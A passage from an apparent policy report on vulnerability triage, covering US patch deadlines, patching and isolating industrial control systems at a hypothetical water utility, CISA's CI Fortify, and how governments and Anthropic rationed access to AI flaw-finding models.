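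The rule binds contractors only if their contracts include it, but the directive instructs agencies to review those contracts. Cloud providers face the firmest enforcement. FedRAMP's new rules also become mandatory on 7 December, six months earlier than FedRAMP had planned. Providers that aren't ready can keep their certification until 7 March 2027 if they agree to a corrective plan, which FedRAMP will announce to every agency. Providers that still aren't ready after that date lose their certification. FedRAMP accepts mitigation, so a provider doesn't always have to install the full fix if it makes a flaw impossible to reach from the internet or to exploit automatically.

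CISA has committed to reviewing the deadlines every year and shortening them if attackers' AI gets better, according to Automox. Automox also expects auditors and insurers to start asking private companies about the same deadlines, as they did with the KEV catalogue. Wiley's lawyers call the federal timetable aggressive and almost unrealistic, and they worry that people will wrongly assume every organisation should follow it.

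### Updating by default

Garrity told CyberScoop that the directive joins similar guidance from India and the United Kingdom. Britain's NCSC, however, asks organisations to update by default and to own the risk of any decision not to, whereas the American rule lets most findings wait unless one of the four answers makes them urgent.

Updating by default works best where updates take little effort. On office laptops and web browsers, one automatic update can close hundreds of flaws, and answering four questions about each flaw would take longer than installing the update. Because a faulty update can break many machines at once, owners need to try each one on a small group first and be able to reverse it. Sorting is worth the effort where every update needs its own test and hours of downtime, as with servers, databases and network equipment. Agencies can easily combine the two approaches because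 CISA's dates are only maximums. An agency that updates its laptops automatically every week will clear much of its 60-day tier without consulting the table. Neither approach solves the problem of a power station or water plant that can stop only once a year.

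## Protecting industrial systems that cannot be patched in time

Power stations, water plants and factories run on operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that manage physical processes. Small, rugged computers called programmable logic controllers open valves and drive pumps. Operators monitor and command these controllers from workstations, mostly ordinary Windows machines, and engineers and suppliers connect from elsewhere through a remote-access gateway. An owner can usually patch the gateway about as easily as an office server, but patching the controllers is often difficult and sometimes impossible.

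### Why controllers stay unpatched

Much of this equipment is old. *You Can't Patch a Running Plant* (Solsona Zea, Moreno González and Stockinger, 2026) describes plants whose control servers still run Windows XP and whose controllers have firmware (built-in software) from 2009. Owners are tied to a supplier's firmware for 15 to 30 years, and the supplier may stop supporting it long before that period ends. All three writers work for infraone, which sells security services to industry, but Tod Beardsley, the former CISA official, gives a similar account in SecurityWeek's *Legacy Systems, Real-World Impacts*. The flawed circuit board may be on an oil field hundreds of miles away. Some boards can't be reprogrammed, so the owner has to buy new hardware, which may not work with the rest of the plant.

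Even when a patch exists, the operations, safety and maintenance teams have to agree to it, and often the quality and compliance teams as well. The supplier may also have to approve it. Engineers then have to test that the patch hasn't broken anything, and if the controller is part of a safety system, they may need to have that system recertified. Many plants can install the patch only during the annual shutdown.

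A patch may also do little to protect an industrial system. Beardsley writes that, until recently, OT devices seldom required a password, because their designers assumed that everyone on the local network could be trusted. Anyone who reaches such a controller can stop a pump with an ordinary command, even after the controller's software is patched.

About a quarter of the operational technology (OT) security advisories that the industrial security company Dragos reviewed in 2025 offered no patch or mitigation, according to Dragos' *Launched* (2026). In several cases, after reporting a flaw that attackers were already using, Dragos waited more than 90 days for the vendor to disclose it.

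In *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!*, Huff, Gandu and Novák (2025) looked for alternatives to patching the flaws in the KEV catalogue. Eight analysts reviewed all 1,391 entries listed by August 2025 and found a specific, usable workaround from the vendor for only 13.4 per cent. They estimated that 65.4 per cent of the entries could plausibly affect an industrial site. That estimate is rough because an AI model sorted the entries by product type, and a flaw in Windows or a web browser counted as relevant. Only two entries were specifically for industrial control software. The flaws that attackers are known to use are therefore mostly in gateways and workstations, which owners can patch more easily than controllers.

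### When a fix costs more than the flaw

Britain's NCSC (2025) and its partner agencies warned in October that merely scanning a network to see what is on it can make old industrial devices freeze or crash. A failed update can do the same, and, as Beardsley puts it, "almost nobody has a spare backup factory." In a plant, a stopped machine is often the harm an attacker would be trying to cause.

Suppose a water utility finds a flaw in the controller that adds chlorine to the water. Patching it today requires an emergency shutdown that costs $200,000, and one update in 50 disables the controller, which costs another $3 million. The expected cost of patching today is $200,000 + 2% × $3 million, or $260,000. The next planned outage is seven months away. If there is a 1% chance that an attacker uses the flaw before then, and the loss would be $5 million, the flaw's expected cost over those months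 is $50,000, about a fifth of the expected cost of patching today.

The utility should install the update at the planned outage. The plant is down then anyway, so the only cost is the $60,000 risk of a dead controller, and the update removes a risk worth about $86,000 in the following year alone. Updating now would carry the same controller risk and add the $200,000 cost of an emergency shutdown. That is worthwhile only if the chance of an attack before the outage is above 4 per cent ($200,000 ÷ $5 million). Nobody knows such probabilities precisely, but an engineer may still be confident that this one is well below 4 per cent.

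Some fixes are never worth an outage. Dragos' *OT Vulnerability Management* reports that for 27 per cent of flaws, repair would reduce risk very little.

### Recording what exists

An invented utility illustrates the rest of the procedure. It has one maintenance outage a year and 40 known flaws: four in its remote-access gateway, 16 in its operator workstations and 20 in its controllers. Five of the controller flaws are in the two chlorine controllers, which the maker still supports. The other 15 are in eight pump controllers whose maker has gone out of business.

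The utility can't decide what to protect until it knows what it owns and what is connected to what. A full record takes a long time to compile, so the NCSC recommends that owners start with the systems whose failure would most harm the business or the country. Systems connected to other companies come next, especially if an outsider can use the connection to change settings or control the process. Overall exposure comes third, and it depends on how many links a system has to outside services whose security settings somebody else controls.

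Our utility would start with chlorine dosing and the main pumps. It would then record the permanent connection a supplier uses to maintain the workstations, then a remote pumping station that reports over a mobile network.

Most of the information already exists in design documents, configuration files and the memories of long-serving staff. Engineers can fill the gaps with passive monitoring, which means listening to network traffic without sending any. If the traffic doesn't match the drawings, they find out whether somebody planned the change and correct the record. Active scanning, which sends messages to every device, should wait for the outage. Even then, the NCSC advises using only methods that each device's manufacturer has tested.

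These checks matter because drawings can omit the most important items. Solsona Zea and colleagues mention the undocumented controller in a cabinet that turns out to run half the plant. A later guide from the NCSC (2026) gives the example of an unsecured radio link that is on no diagram but could let an attacker in.

The finished record also needs protection, because plant equipment changes so slowly that a stolen diagram stays useful for years. The *Dragos 2026 OT Cybersecurity Report* (Lee, 2026) describes a group called Azurite that steals network diagrams and alarm data from industrial companies.

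### Ranking by physical consequence

The ranking rule for systems needs a probability of attack, which is hard to estimate for OT because the sensors behind EPSS rarely see attacks on industrial controllers. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, has developed a method called Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering that starts from the loss instead. As outlined by its portfolio manager Micah Steffenson, in *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*, it involves:

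1. identifying the functions that cannot be allowed to fail;
2. working out exactly how the plant delivers each of them, including the equipment and software it depends on;
3. redesigning the plant so that no digital command can cause the worst failures.

A water utility can't allow its water to become poisonous. Its engineers trace how chlorine gets into the water and find that the dosing pump is large enough to add a dangerous amount if the controller sends that command. They replace it with a pump that physically can't deliver that much. An intruder could still stop the chlorine, so they also install an analyser that has no network connection and sounds an alarm when the chlorine level drops. The controller's flaws remain, but the worst an attacker can do with them is much less serious.

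A pump that is too small to poison anyone will still be safe if an AI tool finds a new flaw next year. Steffenson also argues that redesign is becoming cheaper relative to monitoring and analysts, whose costs are rising. He gives no figures, however, and the laboratory is promoting its own method. The approach works best for a few catastrophic failures that simple hardware can prevent. It is less useful where the danger comes from many small failures at once, or where the process can't run without constant digital control.

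For everything else, the NCSC's 2026 guide says owners who can't do all the work at once should consider a device's role in controlling or monitoring the process, whether a fail-safe or a duplicate would take over, the time and money a change needs, and whether attackers are currently active against organisations like theirs. These factors are close to the ranking rule's terms of loss, probability and effort.

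### Now, next and never

Once the utility has ranked its systems, it can sort the individual flaws. Dragos uses three categories, based on whether attackers are already using a flaw, whether they can reach the affected machine, and whether the flaw would let them interfere with what operators can see or control.

"Now" means the owner should act immediately. "Next" covers flaws that attackers could exploit over a network but that have no direct effect on operations. The owner can handle these with measures such as separating and monitoring networks, or wait for the next maintenance period. "Never" covers flaws that rarely justify any work, though Lee advises watching for signs that attackers have started to use them.

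Dragos classed 71 per cent of the flaws it assessed in 2025 as "next" and 27 per cent as "never". Lee's slides and the company's press release give 2 per cent for "now", while its website gives 3, probably because of rounding. Attackers were using about 4 per cent of the flaws, slightly more than the "now" share, so presumably some of the flaws they used were in places where an attacker could do little damage.

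This sorting depends heavily on where a flaw is. Attackers usually enter through the border with the office network, but Dragos found that only 22 per cent of advisories were about systems there, while 73 per cent were about equipment deep inside control networks. CVSS scores are a poor substitute for this sorting. Dragos considers 15 per cent of them wrong according to its website and slides, but 25 per cent according to its press release (Dragos 2026). The company sells the analysis it recommends, and outsiders cannot easily check its sorting, so an owner should use the three tests without assuming the same percentages.

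The utility's own sorting looks like this:

| System | Flaws | Now | Next | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-access gateway | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Operator workstations | 16 | 0 | 14 | 2 |
| Chlorine controllers | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Pump controllers | 15 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Total | 40 | 2 | 27 | 11 |

Attackers are already using two of the gateway flaws elsewhere, and the gateway faces the internet. The two "never" flaws on the workstations are in a printing feature that the utility has switched off. Nine of the pump controller flaws would let an intruder start or stop a pump, but the controllers already allow anyone on their network to do that, so patching these flaws would gain nothing. The other six would let an intruder permanently disable a controller by overwriting its software, which is much worse than stopping a pump because no spare parts exist.

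Marking a flaw "never" is still a deferral, so the utility should record the reason and the event that would reopen the decision. If somebody switches the printing feature back on, those two flaws move up in priority. The federal patching rule also lets many flaws wait for the next system upgrade, but a controller's next upgrade may be twenty years away, so a written trigger matters much more for controllers.

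### Shielding what stays unpatched

The utility patches the gateway in one evening this week, while engineers who would normally connect from home drive to the plant. Waiting seven months for the outage would be reckless, because if attackers had a 5 per cent chance of getting in each month, their chance over the whole period would be about 30 per cent.

Attackers are still most likely to get in through a remote-access gateway, even one that has been patched. In 73 per cent of the incidents Dragos has handled, they exploited a remote-access system or logged in to one with stolen credentials. While responding to intrusions at American electricity and water utilities, Dragos saw a group it calls Sylvanite exploit flaws in Ivanti's remote-access products within 48 hours of their disclosure. Sylvanite then handed its access to a second group that specialises in industrial systems.

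Owners should therefore remove remote access wherever they can do without it and switch on the rest only when somebody needs it. If the utility opens its gateway for two hours a week instead of leaving it on, outsiders have almost 99 per cent less time to reach it. The NCSC also recommends that outside engineers connect to an intermediate machine, which relays the session to the plant, so that no industrial device is exposed directly to the internet. Solsona Zea and colleagues would also require approval, a time limit and a recording for every session, along with a strong second login factor. Suppliers used to permanent connections may resist, so owners need to put these terms into their contracts.

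The most common defence for equipment that nobody can patch is segmentation, which means dividing a network into zones and allowing only necessary traffic between them. Huff and colleagues used descriptions of known exploits to devise 252 workarounds for 198 KEV flaws, and segmentation was by far the most frequent. They rated over half of the techniques highly effective, but this was their own judgement and they have not yet tested the workarounds on real equipment. Most plants have a lot to gain from segmentation, since Dragos found poor separation between office and industrial networks in 81 per cent of its assessments.

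Our utility puts its pump controllers in a zone that only two workstations can reach. This gives no protection against an intruder who controls one of those workstations. The NCSC treats segmentation around obsolete devices as a temporary measure that should come with a date for replacing the devices. An obsolete device should never enforce the separation itself, because an attacker could break into it too.

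Inside the zone, a filtering device can help by inspecting traffic and dropping messages that match a known attack, which some engineers call a virtual patch. The utility's filter lets ordinary commands through to the pump controllers but blocks any message that tries to rewrite their software, which attacks on the six worst flaws depend on. It can't distinguish a malicious "stop" command from a genuine one. It also needs someone who understands industrial protocols, because office security tools generally can't interpret them.

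Monitoring limits the harm from attacks that get through. According to Dragos, companies with good visibility of their industrial networks contained ransomware there in five days on average, compared with 42 across the industry. Dragos sells monitoring, and part of that gap probably reflects better-run companies buying more of it. SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report* says fewer than 10 per cent of industrial networks worldwide have any monitoring. Staff also need criteria for when to investigate a strange reading, and 82 per cent of the organisations Dragos examined had none. Automatic responses are risky, because a tool that quarantines a suspicious controller can shut down a reactor.

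Replacing the pump controllers is the only way to remove their flaws permanently. Replacing all eight would take 40 hours of downtime, five for each, so the utility has to decide which to replace first and start budgeting now.

### Using the annual outage

Suppose the utility can switch off its control computers for 12 hours during the outage. One combined update fixes all 16 workstation flaws, including the two that didn't matter, and takes four hours with testing. The two chlorine controllers need three hours each. Engineers update one and check that it doses correctly before starting on the other, so that a bad update can't disable both.

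That takes ten hours. In the other two, the staff restart the plant with the cable to the office network unplugged, to find out whether it comes back up without outside help. By the end of the day the utility has fixed 25 of its 40 flaws, including the four in the gateway. The remaining 15 are all in the pump controllers, behind the filter and the zone boundary.

If the utility had spent the outage on the pump controllers, it would have replaced two of the eight and left the workstations and chlorine controllers exposed for another year. In later years, when the updates are smaller, it can spend most of each outage replacing pump controllers. Even if it used all 12 hours for this, it would need at least four outages to replace all eight, unless neighbouring pumping stations can carry the load while one is down.

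### Running the plant cut off from everyone else

So far the utility has been trying to keep attackers out or catch them quickly. On 5 May 2026 CISA launched CI Fortify, an initiative for critical infrastructure such as energy, water, transport and communications that is based on the assumption that these efforts have failed. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA wants operators to assume that in a conflict their phone lines, internet connections and suppliers will be unreliable and intruders will already have some access to the plant.

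Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon have been inside American infrastructure for years, and in April 2026 six federal agencies confirmed that Iranian attackers were exploiting internet-connected industrial devices, disrupting some operations. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, gave the growing speed of AI as one reason for the agency's initiative, according to The Record's *New CISA initiative aims for critical infrastructure to operate offline during cyberattacks*. The same article reports Dragos's finding that a hacker used an AI model to break into a water and drainage utility in Monterrey, Mexico.

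CISA's main goal is isolation, which means cutting a system off from other networks while it continues to deliver its service. Crowell & Moring's *CISA’s “CI Fortify” Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026) describes four steps for operators:

1. Identify critical customers, such as military bases and lifeline services, and set a minimum level of service for them.
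2. Determine which industrial equipment the plant needs to deliver that level on its own.
3. Update emergency plans and engineering so that the plant can run safely for weeks to months without suppliers, remote monitoring, cloud software or the office network.
4. Follow announcements from CISA and the federal agency responsible for the sector, and set up backup ways to communicate with them.

The plan also covers recovery, in case an attacker damages equipment despite the isolation. Operators should document their systems, back up important files, and run drills in which they replace compromised machines and operate the plant by hand. They should also look for anything that would block a repair during a crisis, such as software that has to contact a licence server before it starts.

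CISA modelled this on Australian advice. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), the agency responsible for the country's cyber security, had asked operators to be able to isolate vital systems for three months and to rebuild them completely. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a more technical guide with CISA and other partners. It includes a plan for an imaginary electricity company that disconnects in five stages:

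1. Stop staff who work from home from reaching the industrial network.
2. Stop remote access from within the company's own premises.
3. Cut every link between the industrial network and other company networks.
4. Cut the less important links to other operators' industrial networks.
5. Isolate the vital systems completely.

Operators should decide beforehand what event will trigger each stage, and keep a printed copy of the plan in a secure place. The early stages cost little and close the routes that most attackers use, so an operator can carry them out on a warning alone. The Directorate still wants every operator to build up to complete isolation.

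The water utility has to adapt these steps. An electricity company can choose which customers to supply, but water systems generally aren't built for that, as Andersen pointed out in CyberScoop's *CISA wants critical infrastructure to operate ‘weeks to months’ in isolation*. The utility therefore sets a single target, a minimum pressure throughout its pipes.

Isolation normally leaves the local controllers running, so manual operation is the fallback if they fail. Suppose that running the plant by hand and driving round the pumping stations takes four people per shift. With 21 eight-hour shifts a week, that is 84 person-shifts, or 17 people working five shifts each. If the utility has 11 trained operators, each would have to work more than seven shifts a week. They could manage that for a few days but not for months, so the utility needs to train or borrow six more people. It would quickly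 notice this shortage in a drill but might miss it in a written plan.

Isolation creates risks because isolated systems miss updates, outside experts can't monitor them, and staff who carry files in on USB sticks may also bring in malware. Many utilities also can't isolate every site, because their pumping stations communicate over a phone company's network. The Directorate recommends protecting those links with strong encryption from a dedicated device and treating the phone company's network as hostile.

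### The cost of isolation and the unknown connections

Richard Forno of the University of Maryland, Baltimore County told CSO Online that CISA's plan requires a lot of standby equipment, which many companies won't pay for (*CISA pushes critical infrastructure operators to prepare to work in isolation*, 2026). CISA answers that the same preparations help with storms and ordinary breakdowns, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*. The Australian Signals Directorate says each step towards separation reduces the opportunities for attack, so operators can benefit without finishing the whole programme.

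Forno is probably right about the expensive parts, such as separate switches, servers and communication lines, because CI Fortify is voluntary. Crowell & Moring's lawyers expect CI Fortify to come up in insurance disputes and lawsuits after an attack, which gives companies some reason to act, though a small public utility may not have the money. But a list of vital systems, offline backups, a printed plan and a yearly drill mostly take staff time. Our utility tested its restart without the office network in two hours it already had.

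James Winebrenner, who runs the network security company Elisity, described a more basic problem to CSO Online. Operators can't plan to work without third parties until they can list them, he said, and "Most operators can't." The hidden connections are often ordinary. The Directorate's guide mentions plants that share the office network's login directory, clock, backups or storage. If an operator disconnects such a plant from the office network, staff may be unable to log in to the workstations.

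CISA offers to assess some operators' plants and help them find such connections. In the longer term, Andersen wants manufacturers to supply information about isolation when a customer tests new equipment before delivery, according to Red Sky Alliance. That will help new plants much sooner than plants with 20-year-old controllers. Operators of old plants can find many dependencies by disconnecting systems and seeing what stops, provided they do it during an outage. They need to disconnect all vital systems together, because testing one system alone can miss its dependence on another.

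Disconnecting doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside. Duncan Greatwood of the security company Xage told Infosecurity Magazine that isolation isn't enough if the owner has no control within the plant. An attacker who has lost the connection can't send new commands, but malicious code left on a timer will still run. The operator would then depend on clean backups, staff who have practised restoring them, and physical limits such as the smaller chlorine pump.

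## Deciding whose systems the state helps first

An owner ranking flaws in its systems divides its own budget and mostly weighs its own losses, but a government has to choose between owners. If CISA's engineers spend a month checking whether a power company can run with its outside connections cut, they can't spend it at a water utility, and the people who drink the utility's water have no say in the choice.

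### What a state can ration

Early warning means telling an owner about a flaw before the public hears of it. A warning is easy to send, but every extra recipient could leak it, so officials keep the circle small. Expert assessors are scarce because a team can visit only one plant at a time. Money is scarce too, and it relieves some shortages only slowly. A grant can pay a maintainer for more hours, but it can't supply a second maintainer who understands the code by next month.

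Access to the strongest AI models is different because governments don't own them. Their developers decide who may use them, and they restrict the models that are best at hacking. A government can ask for access, recommend partners or shut a model off. Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) reported that the US government used export controls against two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in June 2026. Anthropic restored them on 1 July.

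A legal deadline uses few of the state's resources because the owner does the work. It may achieve more than a visit from assessors when a large company keeps postponing repairs, but a utility with one technician would miss the deadline.

### How governments list what is vital

Before handing out help, a government needs some idea of which services the country can't do without. In 2019 CISA published a list of 55 National Critical Functions, such as transmitting electricity, supplying water and providing information technology products. A function belongs on the list if its failure would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health and safety. Listing functions makes it hard to overlook a service that no single large firm provides. But an official can't use the list to decide which of thousands of water utilities to call first.

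A presidential memorandum of April 2024 required CISA to keep a list of systemically important entities, the organisations whose failure could cause cascading damage nationwide. The government doesn't publish the names. In March 2025, President Trump ordered a review of the memorandum. A 2013 order had created an earlier list and barred officials from including commercial information technology products on it.

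Britain uses thresholds to identify operators of essential services. Under 2018 regulations, a drinking water supplier generally qualifies if it serves at least 200,000 people, and must then manage its cyber risks and report serious incidents. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, extends these duties to data centres and to firms that manage other companies' computers. It also lets regulators designate critical suppliers.

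The EU's 2022 NIS2 directive covers 18 sectors and sorts organisations mainly by size. In the most critical sectors, which include energy and drinking water, large organisations are "essential" and regulators can inspect them routinely. Medium-sized ones are usually "important", and regulators step in only when there are signs of a problem. Most organisations with fewer than 50 staff fall outside the directive unless their turnover and assets are large. A companion directive gave member states until 17 July 2026 to name their "critical entities", based on how much disruption a failure would cause.

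A large grid operator would qualify almost anywhere. A small utility and a shared piece of software do much worse:

| List | What it contains | Water utility with 20 staff | Open-source library |
|---|---|---|---|
| US critical functions | Functions | Contributes to one | Contributes to one |
| US systemically important entities | Organisations | Very unlikely | Unlikely |
| British essential services | Operators above a threshold | No, if it serves under 200,000 people | No |
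| EU essential and important entities | Mostly medium and large organisations | Usually no | No |

Regulators like to select organizations by size because they can check it, but 20 people can write software that every grid operator runs. The EU covers software separately in its Cyber Resilience Act, which puts most duties on manufacturers and few on volunteers. That is fair to the volunteers, but it leaves officials without a list of the most important software libraries.

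### Who got Mythos Preview, and who didn't

In April 2026 a private company, Anthropic, made the kind of choice that these lists are meant to guide when it decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public and chose who could use it for defence. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners. Four are large technology companies (Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft), three make chips or network equipment (Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco), and two sell security (CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks). The other two are the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

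On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic, and for most members a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new members included power, water, healthcare and communications organisations, which had been scarce in April, and many vendors whose code others depend on. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also got access.

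The 100-million test measures loss, and the preference for vendors reflects how many customers one fix can protect. Anthropic also made every new member meet its security requirements. That helps protect the model from theft, but it excludes organisations with weak defences, which are often the easiest to attack.

But choosing organisations that control important code made sense for finding flaws. Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, also headed *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes how Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found in Firefox two versions earlier. Mozilla writes the browser and can send updates straight to its users, whereas a small water utility has no source code to search and already knows of more flaws than it can fix.

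Anthropic allocated its funding by the same logic, with less justification. It committed up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview and gave $4 million in cash to open-source organisations. The Linux Foundation received $2.5 million of the cash for two open-source security programmes, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and the Apache Software Foundation received $1.5 million. In August the company added a $35 million fund for open-source developers, also in credits, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). The total was up to $135 million in credits and $4 million in cash, or about 34 to 1.

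Credits can pay for drafting patches as well as finding flaws, but maintainers still have to check both, and Anthropic says this human work is the bottleneck. Additional cash for maintainers' time would probably have done more than additional credits. Anthropic has since partnered with Alpha-Omega to help maintainers process reports, and says it wants to move its support from finding flaws towards fixing them.

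CISA was not in the first group given access to Anthropic's Mythos. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April that it had no access, though some other government agencies did. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that the White House was negotiating for wider federal use while officials tried to blacklist Anthropic as a supply chain risk. CISA got full access in June, but Defense One's sources said that the White House had not yet set clear rules for using it. GARP (2026), a risk managers' association, quotes a vice chair of the Federal Reserve as saying that banks of all sizes were also worried about access.

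Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). This favours organisations with staff to lobby, and nobody outside the company can hear an appeal. Anthropic suggested that it might eventually be better for an independent body to run such projects. It has also moved towards open applications, and since 6 October security professionals on any paid plan have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, according to its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

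The security expert Bruce Schneier disputes that being left out mattered so much. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he denies that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models and complains that Anthropic withholds the details needed to judge. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both simulated network attacks, which supports Anthropic on a related skill. On finding flaws alone, Schneier may be partly right, since Anthropic admits that many public models can already find large numbers of them. If so, those outside the project could have started on the simpler flaws without waiting for an invitation.

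### What the executive order of June 2026 asks for

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on the day Anthropic expanded its project. In the text, printed as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the president gave agencies these tasks, among others:

- Within 30 days, CISA was to issue directives and guidance to speed up the defence of civilian agencies. It was also to expand security services and help states, local authorities and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including the strongest AI models where appropriate.
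- Within 30 days, the Treasury was to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators. Its job is to stop people from scanning the same software twice, confirm flaws, and set priorities for fixing them and distributing patches.
- Within 30 days, the White House budget office was to look for existing grant money for applicants developing AI tools that find flaws.
- Within 60 days, the government's personnel office was to widen a hiring route for security specialists.
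- Within 60 days, several agencies were to design a voluntary scheme in which AI developers give the government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. The government would also help to choose those partners.

The last task would give officials a formal role in decisions that Anthropic had made largely on its own. But all of it depends on available funds, and the order gives no hospital or utility a legally enforceable right to help.

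CISA issued BOD 26-04, with its new patch deadlines, eight days after the order. The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, in mid-July, about two weeks after the 30-day deadline. It said the clearinghouse had already begun taking in and ranking flaws. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the voluntary scheme for AI models.

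Reports to Gold Eagle arrive through VINCE, a system run by CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University, where software sorts them before human analysts decide what to do. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC lacks the funding for enough analysts. If she is right, reports to Gold Eagle could wait for an analyst before they join the queue that maintainers already have. Moussouris also warned that a central store of unpatched flaws would be a tempting target for hackers.

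Companies have their own reasons to hesitate. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) cites a lawyer who warns that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by reporting its flaws to Gold Eagle. Banks can also choose between several private schemes, including Lightwell, run by IBM and Red Hat, Akrites, run by the Linux Foundation, and Athena, run by the software security company Chainguard.

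Alex Stamos, the security chief of Corridor, an AI coding security firm, thinks the government should restore CISA's staff and partnerships instead of setting up something new. Others see a narrower use for Gold Eagle. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, told Cybersecurity Dive that telling people about a flaw and what to do about it was an important job for the government. Officials know things about foreign hackers' plans that a maintainer can't, so they can help most with the ranking, and less by scanning software that many others are already scanning.

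The order relies on people who may not stay in their jobs. The Pentagon's chief information officer replaced Sean Cairncross as national cyber director in November, and CISA still had no permanent head, according to *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

### When to tell the maintainers

Whoever finds a flaw decides when to tell its maintainer, and when there are hundreds of flaws, choosing when to report each one is also a form of triage. Suppose an AI search finds 40 serious flaws in a library whose maintainer has ten hours a week to work on it. Reading and checking each report takes two hours, and fixing the flaw takes another three.

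If the finder sends the 40 reports at two a week, the maintainer fixes them as they arrive and finishes in 20 weeks. A flaw waits about ten weeks on average. If all 40 arrive on one day, the maintainer has to read them all to find the urgent ones, which takes eight weeks. The work still ends in week 20, but the average wait rises to about 14 weeks.

Publication deadlines make the difference much larger. With 90 days for each report, the maintainer who got everything at once would have fixed 16 flaws by the deadline, and the finder would publish the other 24 without a patch. With the 30 days that Anthropic will allow for serious flaws from January 2027, the maintainer would still be reading the reports, and all 40 flaws would become public unpatched. If the finder sent two reports a week, the maintainer would meet either deadline. This is presumably why Anthropic promises to agree on a pace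 before it sends anyone a large batch.

Anthropic's May report says that some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design patches, while others asked it to send findings directly, without the usual check. A serious flaw that Mythos Preview finds takes two weeks on average to patch.

Holding reports back also carries risks. In May Anthropic knew of 827 confirmed serious flaws that it had not yet reported to maintainers. Nobody could fix them, and owners had no reason to put affected systems behind a firewall. An attacker who found one of the flaws independently would have faced no special defences.

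In the example, pacing the reports does not slow repairs, because the maintainer could not have worked any faster. But if the maintainer had known that 38 more reports were coming, they might have asked for help or replaced a whole faulty component. A finder can solve this by giving the maintainer the total number and a rough idea of severity at the start, then sending the details in order, worst first.

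Owners outside the project are harder to help without also helping attackers. As a compromise, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, began in July 2025 to announce which product was affected and when the disclosure deadline would fall, within a week of reporting a flaw and without technical details. Owners can use the notice to prepare to patch or to check that the product is not exposed. Attackers can also use it to decide where to look, although it helps them little if the product is large.

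Most rules for finders are still voluntary. Anthropic describes the usual one as waiting 90 days before publishing a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch appears, if that comes sooner. On 15 July CISA, the US National Security Agency and partners in Britain, the Netherlands and Japan issued joint guidance on best practice, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026). But since 11 September 2026, the EU has required manufacturers to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. None of this stops a researcher from publishing at once, and Moussouris points out that a clearinghouse can coordinate only "the people inside the tent".

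### CISA's assessors and their first visits

CISA has fewer people to send out than it had two years ago. Cybersecurity Dive reported that by about January 2026 at least 998 employees, more than a third of its workforce, had quit, been laid off or moved elsewhere since President Trump took office. In an internal memo of 5 November, Madhu Gottumukkala, then its acting director, acknowledged a vacancy rate of about 40 per cent across key mission areas and said the cuts had limited what CISA could do. He later insisted that "we have the staff that we need," but the memo seems more reliable, since he wrote it for staff who knew the situation.

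The administration has since approved 329 new hires, about a third of the number who left. CISA's regional offices, which make a large share of the visits to operators, lost many people to layoffs, retirements and forced moves. Nick Andersen, the current acting director, told reporters in May that the offices were high on the list for new staff, according to Cybersecurity Dive. New assessors still need time to learn how a power station or a water plant works.

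These teams carry out the visits under CI Fortify, CISA's programme to help operators keep running while cut off from other networks. CyberScoop reported that Andersen declined to name the operators in the pilot but said the pilot would focus on those that support national security, defence, public health and safety, and economic continuity. In practice, defence came first. The National CIO Review's *CISA Launches CI Fortify to Strengthen National Infrastructure Security* lists systems tied to radar, dams, satellite communications and weapons support among the early subjects.

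This order makes sense for a programme that prepares for war, but it would be harder to defend as a general rule because criminals also attack hospitals and town water systems in peacetime. CISA's other services have used broader criteria. In 2025 its shared services programme prioritised five sectors (energy, water, communications, healthcare and transport) and selected organisations within them by risk (CISA, 2025). An earlier pilot of those services planned to reach up to 100 organisations in a year, according to CISA's *Piloting New Ground*.

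Keeping the names secret is reasonable, since an enemy with a list of assessed plants would know which ones the government values most. CISA could still publish how it chooses, how many operators applied and how many it turned down. Without that information, a utility that gets no visit can't tell whether CISA ranked it low or never considered it.

### Four principles for sharing out help

Officials and companies have used at least four principles, often without naming them. One is greatest consequence, which means first helping the organisation whose failure would do the most damage. Anthropic's 100-million test follows this principle, as do CISA's defence pilot and most of the national lists. The principle's weakness is that the most important operators can often pay for their own protection.

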